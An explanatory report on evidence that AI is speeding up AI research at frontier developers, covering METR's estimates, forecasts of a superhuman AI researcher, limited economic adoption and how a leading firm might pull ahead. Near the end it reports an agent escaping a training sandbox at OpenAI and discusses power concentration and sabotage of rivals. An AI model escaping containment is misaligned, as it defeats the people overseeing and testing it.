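The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while Anthropic's human workforce keeps growing at about the old rate. AI therefore has to provide more and more uplift to maintain the new pace. Cotra concludes that the uplift might be about 10 after several months of faster progress, but says it could be substantially more or less.

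How much the third step adds depends on how long AI has been driving the acceleration. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year and now grows 2.5 times as fast. This initially requires an uplift of 6.25. After two months, efficiency is about a third higher than it would have been at the old pace. If research gets harder in proportion to efficiency (b = 1 in Jones's equation), maintaining the faster pace requires an uplift of about 11 after two months and about 32 after six. An uplift of 10 therefore makes sense if AI has driven progress this fast for only a couple of months, or if research is getting harder more slowly than b = 1 implies.

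The first step is also sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cited annual growth of about threefold in algorithmic efficiency and four- to fivefold in training compute. At those rates, doubling overall progress would require algorithms to improve 3.3 to 3.5 times as fast, and the second step alone would give an uplift of about 11 or 12.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring nine more people for every researcher would achieve less, because large teams duplicate some of their work and spend time coordinating.

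### Staff estimates and code output

Anthropic's employees gave a similar number. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions, they estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The models in that trial were much weaker than today's. METR (2026) reported in February that its follow-up study probably underestimated the benefit, because it was missing many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. So the polls may be wrong, but METR's experiments are not a reliable replacement.

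Doing tasks faster is also different from producing more value. METR (2026) asked about the two separately in a survey from May. A researcher who uses AI to make twenty charts in the time one used to take appears to be working twenty times faster, but might have needed only two of them.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated the uplift from AI using code output instead of asking people for estimates. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic merged eight times as much code per contributor per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent about half their time coding, that AI had not helped with the other half, and that the two kinds of work could partly replace each other. Under these assumptions, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

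Kwa's estimate stays within 3% of 2.8 across a wide range of elasticities of substitution between coding and other work. If the two are poor substitutes, researchers soon have all the code they can use, so an eightfold rise in code implies that AI made coding extremely fast and freed a lot of time for other work. If they are good substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speed-up per hour explains the same rise.

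The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for comparable tasks when they could use AI, though the true figure could plausibly be from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as before, the real increase in output is about 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2.1. Some of the new code may also have little value. But output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to eight times. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, so wordiness probably explains little of the later growth. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift was about 2.5.

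Kwa's figure is one-fourth of Cotra's, partly because Kwa counted only the benefit from coding agents in the second quarter, while Cotra's estimate covers all the work researchers were doing in October. Under Kwa's equation, code output would have to rise a hundredfold for coding alone to produce a tenfold uplift. So if Cotra is right, AI must also be helping a great deal with other work, such as designing experiments and interpreting results.

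In all the estimates, the pace of progress has risen by much less than the labour uplift. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which overall research speed is proportional to labour raised to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.8 would then make research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. A tenfold uplift would make research about 3.5 times as fast, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find.

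### What the developers report

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its work have risen quickly. In April 2026 it judged that AI was well short of doubling its overall pace of progress, and that AI helped mostly with carrying out engineering work rather than with research judgement. By late September, according to Mowshowitz, the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more.

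The share of Anthropic's research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% by August. This measures how people and AI divide the work, not how much faster the work gets done. The share could rise because an agent took over a report that nobody urgently needed, which wouldn't speed up the next model. It also wouldn't count a crucial experiment that a researcher closely directed an agent through, though that might speed up the model. The figure is also based on Anthropic's own ratings. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

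OpenAI's reports also describe heavy use of AI and frequent human intervention, but the company has not published an estimate comparable to METR's of how much faster its models are improving.

### Longer tasks and the problem of judgement

METR also tests what AI can do without help. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

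AI did worse on tasks where success was harder to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test resembles the research decisions that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI still mostly make themselves. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

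In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work, which give the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. He compares these lengths with those that METR's trend implies for models with the same scores on the capability index, and with those in AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Naam had already set out a sceptic's view of recursive self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

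| Company | Length implied by METR's trend, as a multiple of the internal figure | Length in AI 2027, as a multiple of the internal figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33 | 111 |
| Google | 41 | 114 |

The gap at OpenAI also widened between June and October, because internal task lengths grew much more slowly than the forecasts.

Gaps this large need not mean a long delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's rate real work would be about 18 months behind the tests. But progress on real work has been slower than that, and if it stays slower, the delay will grow. Naam gives a strong reason not to treat 27 hours on METR's tests as 27 hours of ordinary laboratory work.

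Naam's data are less informative about the present speed-up, because a developer can move much faster even with agents that complete only short tasks, provided that people quickly check the results and assign the next ones. METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic compares the benchmark scores of successive models, not their time horizons, so it would reflect faster progress even if a person had to guide every step. But the scores share one of the weaknesses Naam identifies, because most of the benchmark tasks are well specified.

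### Did Anthropic just have one good year?

Another sceptical view is that Anthropic did speed up, but because of an older technique. In 2024, developers began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason before they answered. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of these reasoning models. Reasoning models performed better from the start and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

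nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread to which the blogger has added since METR's report, notes that the 2024 change appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, by about the same factor. If AI agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the industry's best models should by now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company has doubled its pace once. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

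METR allows for some of this, saying that factors other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about why the faster pace has continued. METR attributes most of it to AI, but the evidence for that is largely redacted, so nostalgebraist's explanation remains a serious alternative for anyone relying on the public data. That explanation also fits METR's finding that the speed-up is smaller when models from all developers are included.

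Other sceptics suspect that one model, Mythos, accounts for much of the change. It was larger than the Opus models before it and scored very well. Mowshowitz says that if the graph showed only public models, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed. But the internal models' scores kept rising quickly after Mythos, which makes this much harder to believe. Including the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

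A mixture of the two is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay refitted METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper trend, which fits quite well if the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. The continuing speed-up would then be smaller than METR's central estimate but still within METR's plausible range.

### A faster pace or an accelerating one

Even if AI has permanently doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, that pace won't necessarily keep rising. A factory that installs better machines may permanently double its output without doubling it again the next year. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement in AI must increase the pace further, even as research gets harder.

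Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages and asks what METR's findings imply about each:

- Better AI provides more research labour. Davidson thinks this stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate gain in capability brought a large increase in labour.
- More labour produces more research. This seems somewhat stronger than he thought, since extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without computing power becoming a bottleneck.
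- More research makes AI better. He thinks this is slightly stronger, partly because reinforcement learning made progress easier than expected.

The three stages are linked, so sceptics who doubt that AI supplied the extra labour still have to explain why progress sped up. If ordinary research caused the speedup, then research must yield more progress than most people thought, which also makes a self-sustaining loop more likely.

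Davidson calls METR's report strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. He is unsure whether it will, mainly because computing power may become a bottleneck later.

In the elasticity equation, if labour and experiment compute have equal weights, extra labour alone can make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast only if the elasticity is above about 0.57. The doubling is therefore evidence against the most severe bottlenecks. At Epoch AI's figure of 0.7, a 2.5-fold speed-up would take about 12 times as much labour, which happens to be the uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. At that elasticity, even unlimited labour could raise the pace of algorithmic progress only fivefold, so Anthropic would already have reached half the maximum.

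Anthropic's total supply of chips was also growing throughout. METR concluded that training compute had not grown faster than before, but this does not show that research could speed up with a fixed supply of chips. If Anthropic stopped getting new chips, it would lose the direct benefit of larger training runs and might also miss methods that work only at larger scale.

More measurements of the same kind would help show whether the loop is compounding, but probably not right away. dprkay reads METR's recent trend as 29 index points a year, which implies about 15 a year at the old pace. The table shows how far a developer would advance if it returned to the old pace, kept the new one, or gained 20% more each quarter than the quarter before.

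| Points gained after | Old pace | New pace, steady | New pace, accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 6 months | 8 | 15 | 19 |
| 9 months | 11 | 22 | 32 |
| 12 months | 15 | 29 | 47 |

After three months, steady and accelerating progress differ by only about one and a half points, no more than the gap dprkay noticed between versions that seemed to come from the same underlying model. After a year the difference would be obvious, unless the models had reached the top of the benchmarks by then. METR says Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

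An accelerating score would still not prove that AI was the cause. To show that, developers would have to publish their rate of algorithmic progress separately from the growth of their training runs, along with their experiment compute and staff numbers. If AI drives a compounding loop, algorithmic progress should keep speeding up even when experiment compute and hiring do not. A developer could also take its newest model away from some randomly chosen research teams for a month and compare their results with those of the other teams. This would measure the labour uplift directly, though a month would be too short to show how that uplift affects the next model.

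Data from other companies would help test nostalgebraist's explanation. OpenAI got its benefit from reasoning training in 2024, so a second acceleration there in 2026 would be hard to explain the same way. If instead OpenAI's agents did more and more of its research while its models kept improving at the 2024 pace, METR's explanation of events at Anthropic would look much weaker.

### When might AI do all the research?

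METR's report changed several forecasters' minds. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, regularly updates its predictions. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when a developer would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

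By November they were forecasting a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's figures that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029.

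They used several methods, most of which pointed to 2027:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Growing research speed-up for each index point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of labour uplift | mid-2028 |

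The full model gives a later date if the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

Benjamin Todd reached a similar conclusion in November from Anthropic's automation levels. Mowshowitz reports that in Todd's extrapolation, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Jack Clark was a little more cautious in an earlier forecast, giving at least a 60% chance that AI research would be done without people by the end of 2028. Cotra says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

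Nearly all of these forecasts rely on Anthropic's data and several use METR's estimate, so they are less independent than they might appear. Projections of automation levels also depend heavily on the choice of curve. If the share of work that AI does under only high-level supervision rose by another 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100% in about February 2028. If it followed the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, it would be above 90% by February 2027. In both cases people would still be approving the results, and the last remaining work might be the hardest to hand over.

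Forecasters have recently been too cautious. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That is a reason to take a 2027 date seriously, but METR's results on judgement and Naam's on real tasks are reasons to expect the last stages to take longer than the trends imply.

Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. On their forecast, AI would become able to do other office jobs at about the same time as AI research, or soon after. Insurers, law firms and hospitals would then have at most a year or two to hand over much of their work to AI before it could run a developer's research without people.

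## How far has AI changed the wider economy so far?

By late 2026, most insurers, law firms and hospitals had handed very little of their work to AI. The share of American workers using generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) for their jobs barely changed during the year in which Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled. It rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*), then fell to 40.5% in August. All three figures come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. The August fall may be a blip, but the surveys show no sign that ordinary work was changing as fast as AI research.

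### Many users, few hours

More US firms are using AI. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. In health care and social assistance, it rose from 18.1% to 27.6%.

Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable because the Census Bureau has changed its question. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, explains that until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. It then asked about any business function, and the share answering yes jumped from about 10% to about 18%. Since 19 October 2026, it has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI" because of an executive order. The rise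 from 17.3% to 24.6% happened between these two changes, so it is probably real.

Other ways of counting firms give much higher numbers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses tracked by Ramp, a corporate spending company, were paying for AI in September 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used it. But a firm can count as a user even if hardly anyone there relies on AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

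Harvard University estimates that Americans spent 5.3% of their working hours using generative AI in August, and that it saved them 2.1% of all working hours, or about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over everyone. The savings are very uneven. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 adults in the summer, found that 55% of workers did not use AI regularly. Another 9% said it saved them at least eight hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all the time saved.

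AI companies' revenue is smaller still as a share of the economy. You and Bye estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $105 billion in August, about 0.3% of US output. Some of that revenue comes from customers abroad, so American spending is an even smaller share.

| Measure for the United States, August to October 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Adults under 65 who use generative AI for any purpose | 61% |
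| Businesses paying for AI, among those Ramp tracks | over 50% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Working hours spent using generative AI | 5.3% |
| Working hours saved by generative AI | 2.1% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, compared with GDP | 0.3% |

Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and an engineer who runs twenty agents all day each count as one user, but the engineer may bring in a thousand times as much revenue. This helps explain how revenue can grow quickly while the number of users hardly changes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, so most of the growth probably came from people and firms that already used AI and started using much more. By all of these measures, AI is still far from broadly deployed.

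### Productivity and jobs

If workers had used all the time they saved with AI to produce more, a saving of 2.1% would have raised output by about 2% since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, or a little over half a percentage point a year. Productivity growth often varies by more than that for unrelated reasons. The actual gain was probably smaller, because some workers would have spent part of the saved time on other things.

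US output per hour rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by an average of 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. Productivity growth has therefore recovered from a weak period, but only to about its long-run average.

Economists disagree about whether AI has contributed to the recovery. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve think the recovery mostly began before generative AI spread, and that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small. They completed most of their analysis in June. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, had also thought the gains from AI were missing from national statistics, but changed his mind in March 2026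 after a large upward revision.

Later figures partly support Imas. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. At nonfinancial corporations, it rose 5.0% over the year. But one quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change, and manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the same year.

The evidence on jobs is similar. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 95.7% saw no change, 2.3% saw an increase and 2.0% saw a decrease. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

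That survey ended before most of 2026's new models came out. Total hours worked in US businesses grew only 0.2% in the year to the third quarter, while output grew 2.6%. AI could be one reason hours grew so little, but slow growth in the number of available workers would have the same effect. Carollo and colleagues see some evidence that AI has affected early-career workers and a few narrow occupations.

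### Growth from building data centres

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision from the first estimate of 3.4% to consumer spending, software and the construction of AI infrastructure. Growth also reached 4% in the second quarter of 2025 but fell to 0.2% by the end of that year, so one strong quarter is not unusual.

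Building a data centre adds to economic output even if nobody ever uses it, but using AI raises output only if people and firms produce more with it.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. But GDP counts only what a country produces. If an American company buys a $100,000 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100,000, so GDP doesn't change. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter, AI-related imports subtracted about as much from US growth as AI-related investment added.

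Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter, data-centre spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports. This extra spending had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3% in total since mid-2024. Higher share prices, which encourage people to spend more, brought the effect to about 0.6%. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, puts the contribution to growth much higher, at 1.3 percentage points (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). That figure is hard to reconcile with how much of the equipment is imported.

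The boom has also coincided with less building elsewhere. Furman reports that over the past year, spending on new factories fell 22% after adjusting for construction costs, and spending fell 13% for both offices and warehouses. The extra demand from the boom raises interest rates, which makes other projects more expensive. Rainey reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) that home building shrank at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter, while investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4%.

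Furman's estimates leave out any gain from using AI. He believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but says the signs are debatable. So far, building AI has had a small effect on US output, and the effect of using it is harder to see.

### Where Christiano's test stands

Christiano expects world output to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling would take growth of about 19% a year. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). At 3.1% a year, output takes about 23 years to double.

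AI's effect may be somewhat larger than those figures, because war and a 41% rise in oil prices held back growth in 2026 and the AI boom offset some of the damage. Imports also matter less for the world as a whole, since a server made in Taiwan counts towards Taiwan's output. But growth would have to increase about sixfold. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' output by only 0.8% over three years.

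The slow start makes an early four-year doubling very unlikely. Given growth of 3.5% in 2025 and the IMF's forecasts for 2026 and 2027, the table shows how fast the world economy would have to grow afterwards to double in four years.

| Four-year period | Growth needed after 2027 |
|---|---|
| 2025–2028 | 81% in 2028 |
| 2026–2029 | 37% a year for two years |
| 2027–2030 | 25% a year for three years |
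| 2028–2031 | 19% a year for four years |

The test is still undecided because neither doubling has happened. If growth never gets fast enough, neither will.

Some forecasters expect Christiano's prediction to fail. In online discussions that began before Anthropic's research sped up, one argued that superintelligence was probably only a few years away, too soon for weaker systems to spread and double output. Another offered to bet against Christiano at odds of two to one. A third considered the case where superintelligence came soon and software drove the explosion, and did not expect world growth to reach even 25% a year before AI was far beyond human ability. Forecasts made after METR's report, which predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, make these views more plausible.

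In the simple model in *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, the prediction comes true if AI output triples each year but fails if it grows tenfold. If the rest of the economy grows 3% a year, the dividing line is about 3.2-fold annual growth in AI output. According to Todd, the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026.

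The prediction would fail if AI output kept growing as fast as revenue has since 2025. But revenue is still tiny compared with the economy, and the prediction depends on how fast AI output grows once it is large. Todd doubted that Anthropic could sustain its pace, because there was not enough computing power. Real AI is also far from the perfect substitute for workers that the model assumes, and its output would grow more slowly if people remained essential to many jobs.

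Christiano's prediction could come true even if a superhuman AI researcher existed in 2027. Robots, factories and power stations might still take years to build, so output could double over four years before it doubled in one. That four-year doubling would come only after AI had surpassed people.

### Why AI's ability has outrun its impact

Errors in the statistics might explain part of the gap. Official figures change a lot after they first appear, as the jump from 3.4% to 4.3% in a single month shows. They may also miss improvements in service, or work that employees do with free chatbots. Surveys of working hours can miss agents that run unattended overnight. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which US executives perceived larger productivity gains than the data showed. The executives may have noticed something the data missed, or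 they may have been too optimistic.

If measurement is the main problem, later revisions should raise estimates of productivity growth for 2025 and 2026, and firms that use AI heavily should grow their sales and profits faster than other firms. But even if the estimates were too low by two percentage points a year, world growth would be about 5%, far below 19%.

Adoption lag explains more. Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee in June that faster work on single tasks does not automatically make a firm more productive, because the firm often has to invest in other changes. An insurer whose staff write reports twice as fast will not settle claims much sooner if each report still waits a week for a manager's approval.

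AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took, according to Harvard University. But *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers used it. Some workers use AI for a task while others doing the same task don't, which suggests that AI's limitations aren't the only obstacle and that many workers could already benefit from AI but haven't started using it.

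If this explanation is right, hours of use and productivity should keep rising for several years even if AI stops improving, because firms will still be catching up with what it can already do. New firms should gain first, since they have fewer old procedures to replace. Yotzov and colleagues did find higher use at younger firms.

Another possibility is that AI still lacks skills that most jobs require, or makes too many mistakes to work alone. Naam's comparison of internal company data with METR's trend suggests that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than in tests. An agent that gets 95% of invoices right may save an accounts department very little if someone has to check every invoice to find the other 5%.

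If missing skills are what limit AI's effect, change would be more abrupt. An occupation might change little for years, then quickly once AI could do the whole job without constant checking. Software should change first, and the St. Louis Fed reports that the information sector, which includes software and publishing, has had the highest adoption since 2023. Employment in other occupations would show little change beforehand, because firms would have no reason to cut staff until AI became reliable enough.

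Computing power for customers is also scarce. In spring 2026, Todd estimated that all the world's AI chips could do the work of about 100 million people with GPT-5's abilities. That is fewer than the number of workers in the United States, and developers also need chips for research. The models and chips of the time therefore could not have supported broad deployment across the world, even if every firm had wanted it.

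A shortage of computing power cannot explain why so many people don't use AI, since a few questions a day take very little computing and free chatbots are widely available. The shortage matters more for agents that work for hours. Todd estimated that a high-end chip renting for about $2 an hour could run ten workers of GPT-5's ability, and thought the rent could rise towards $50 an hour as AI approached human ability. If computing power becomes the main limit, prices should rise, and AI should spread first in work such as programming and finance, where an extra hour of labour is worth the most. Other industries would have to wait for more chips or for models that cost less to run.

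Faster AI research would ease some of these limits much more than others. It could give models the skills they lack and get more work out of each chip within months, but an insurer would still need time to rewrite its procedures and a hospital would still need approval for new ones. If adoption lag is the main cause of the gap, a software intelligence explosion would widen the gap before the rest of the economy began to catch up.

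## Would one firm pull ahead, and would outsiders notice?

An AI developer could go through a software intelligence explosion while most insurers and hospitals were still rewriting their procedures. Other AI developers would keep up more easily because they already have large data centres, skilled researchers and similar methods. Whether they kept up would depend on how far behind they started, how quickly they learned what the leader had discovered, and how sharply progress accelerated.

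### Gaps between developers and between models

Outsiders can't measure exactly how far apart the leading developers are. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published scores for how well their models predict text, but each company tested its models on its own private code. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the scores therefore can't be compared.

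Past leads seem to have lasted months rather than years. If Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 came from reasoning training, as nostalgebraist suspects, the company benefited from it about a year later than OpenAI. Anthropic's sales then surged in the second quarter of 2026, but Mowshowitz thinks competition from better models was slowing its growth by the third. An advantage that customers see come and go within months is probably not very large, although customers see only released models.

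The gap between released and unreleased models is easier to estimate, at least at Anthropic, which used Mythos internally for about four months before releasing it. On the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models have recently gained about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before. A four-month delay now leaves the public about 10 points behind, whereas at the earlier rate it would have left them about 5 behind. For comparison, 15.5 points separate OpenAI's GPT-4o from o1, its first reasoning model. Faster research therefore widens the gap even if a developer is no more secretive than before.

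OpenAI also has a stronger model than the ones it sells. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the company's text-prediction scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2, and improved again with the next internal model. A developer can also get more out of a publicly available model by running it with more computing power. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster Mowshowitz quotes, loosely guesses that AI companies use about 10,000 times as much computing power to run their models as members of the public do.

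### How ideas leave a company

Hanson expected leaks and shared methods to keep competitors close together. Publications are the most obvious way for methods to spread. DeepSeek, for example, has described how its agents build practice environments, so other developers can try the same approach. Frontier developers are more guarded about their best methods, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment show. Even scores alone can help a competitor. Pachocki (2026) acknowledges in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing OpenAI's scores gives rivals a clearer picture of where the company stands.

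Staff take ideas with them when they change jobs. A researcher who remembers which nine of ten promising methods failed can save a new employer nine expensive experiments without taking any documents. Fewer ideas may spread this way as AI does more of the research. If agents run thousands of experiments and people read only summaries, each person who leaves knows a smaller share of what the company has learned.

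Theft can close a gap all at once, because a trained model is a set of files and a thief who copies them gets the model without training it. The thief still needs chips to run the model, and the developer's code and know-how to build a successor. Keeping a model private does not protect it from theft, and may make it a more attractive target.

Rivals can also copy a model through distillation. A rival opens ordinary customer accounts, sends the model a large number of questions and tasks, and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. The rival needs access to the original model but doesn't need to know how it works, so a developer can prevent this by keeping the model entirely to itself. If the developer still sells an older model, rivals can distil that one, which may bring them close to the developer's previous generation but not its current one.

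Withholding a model therefore makes it harder for rivals to catch up, but they can still make the same discoveries themselves. They read many of the same papers, buy similar chips and now have their own AI agents.

### How a three-month lead could grow

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one three months behind the other. Each takes six months to double its software efficiency for the first time. The table covers three cases, in which each later doubling takes 25% longer than the one before, the same time, or 25% less time. The figures show how much more AI work the leader gets from each chip than the follower does.

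| Months since the leader started | Progress slows down | Progress stays steady | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 18 | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 2.7 times |
| 21 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 5.3 times |
| 23 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 28 times |

The follower is always three months behind, but if progress accelerates, the leader makes more and more progress in those three months. At month 12, a follower with twice as many chips as the leader could still run more AI researchers. At month 23, it would need 28 times as many chips to keep up.

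Leaks would greatly reduce the leader's advantage. If the follower could copy every improvement within a month, the advantage at month 23 would be 5.3-fold instead of 28-fold. But rivals would have to learn about each discovery very quickly, since by that point the leader would be doubling its efficiency about every week.

The acceleration would end before month 24, once experiments took too long or software neared its limits. The follower would then start to catch up. A huge advantage might last only a few months, unless the leader used it to do something lasting, such as sabotaging its rivals or gaining control of their chips.

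If progress doesn't keep accelerating, which Davidson thinks is still quite possible, a three-month lead will remain modest. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, and a regulator that took about as long would be roughly as far behind the developer as the follower is. In the accelerating case, by month 21, a three-month-old report would describe software less than a fifth as efficient as the developer's current version.

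### What people lose if research speeds up first

If AI spread through the economy first, people would have some warning because they would see it take over tasks at work. Governments could change laws on employment, liability or security while the technology was still limited. If the fastest gains happened inside one developer, most people would know only its older products. Chan and colleagues warn that AI-enabled pandemics, attacks on critical infrastructure and large-scale job losses could then arrive much faster than society could adapt.

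The developer would also have less experience of how its systems fail. A hospital might discover that an agent misreads unusual medical records, or a bank might find that it approves fraudulent payments when the request is worded politely. A developer's own staff would be less likely to notice either problem because they use agents mainly for code and experiments. Internal use does reveal some serious failures. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to contain it. But nobody else can learn from such an incident if the developer keeps it secret.

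A large lead could also give one company or state enormous power. Chan and colleagues fear that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one and severely weaken checks and balances between and within countries. Leaders who want to do something illegal or dangerous now need many employees, officials or soldiers to cooperate, but they might not if they had millions of capable AI workers. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive lead might also attack before that happened.

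Keeping the fastest gains in a few places also has advantages. A government could put inspectors in a handful of developers much more easily than in every company that uses their models. Criminals couldn't use a dangerous new ability they had no access to. A developer with a clear lead could also slow down without losing it. If it were three months ahead, it could spend two months on safety tests and still be in front, while a developer level with its rivals would fall behind immediately. OpenAI says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost".

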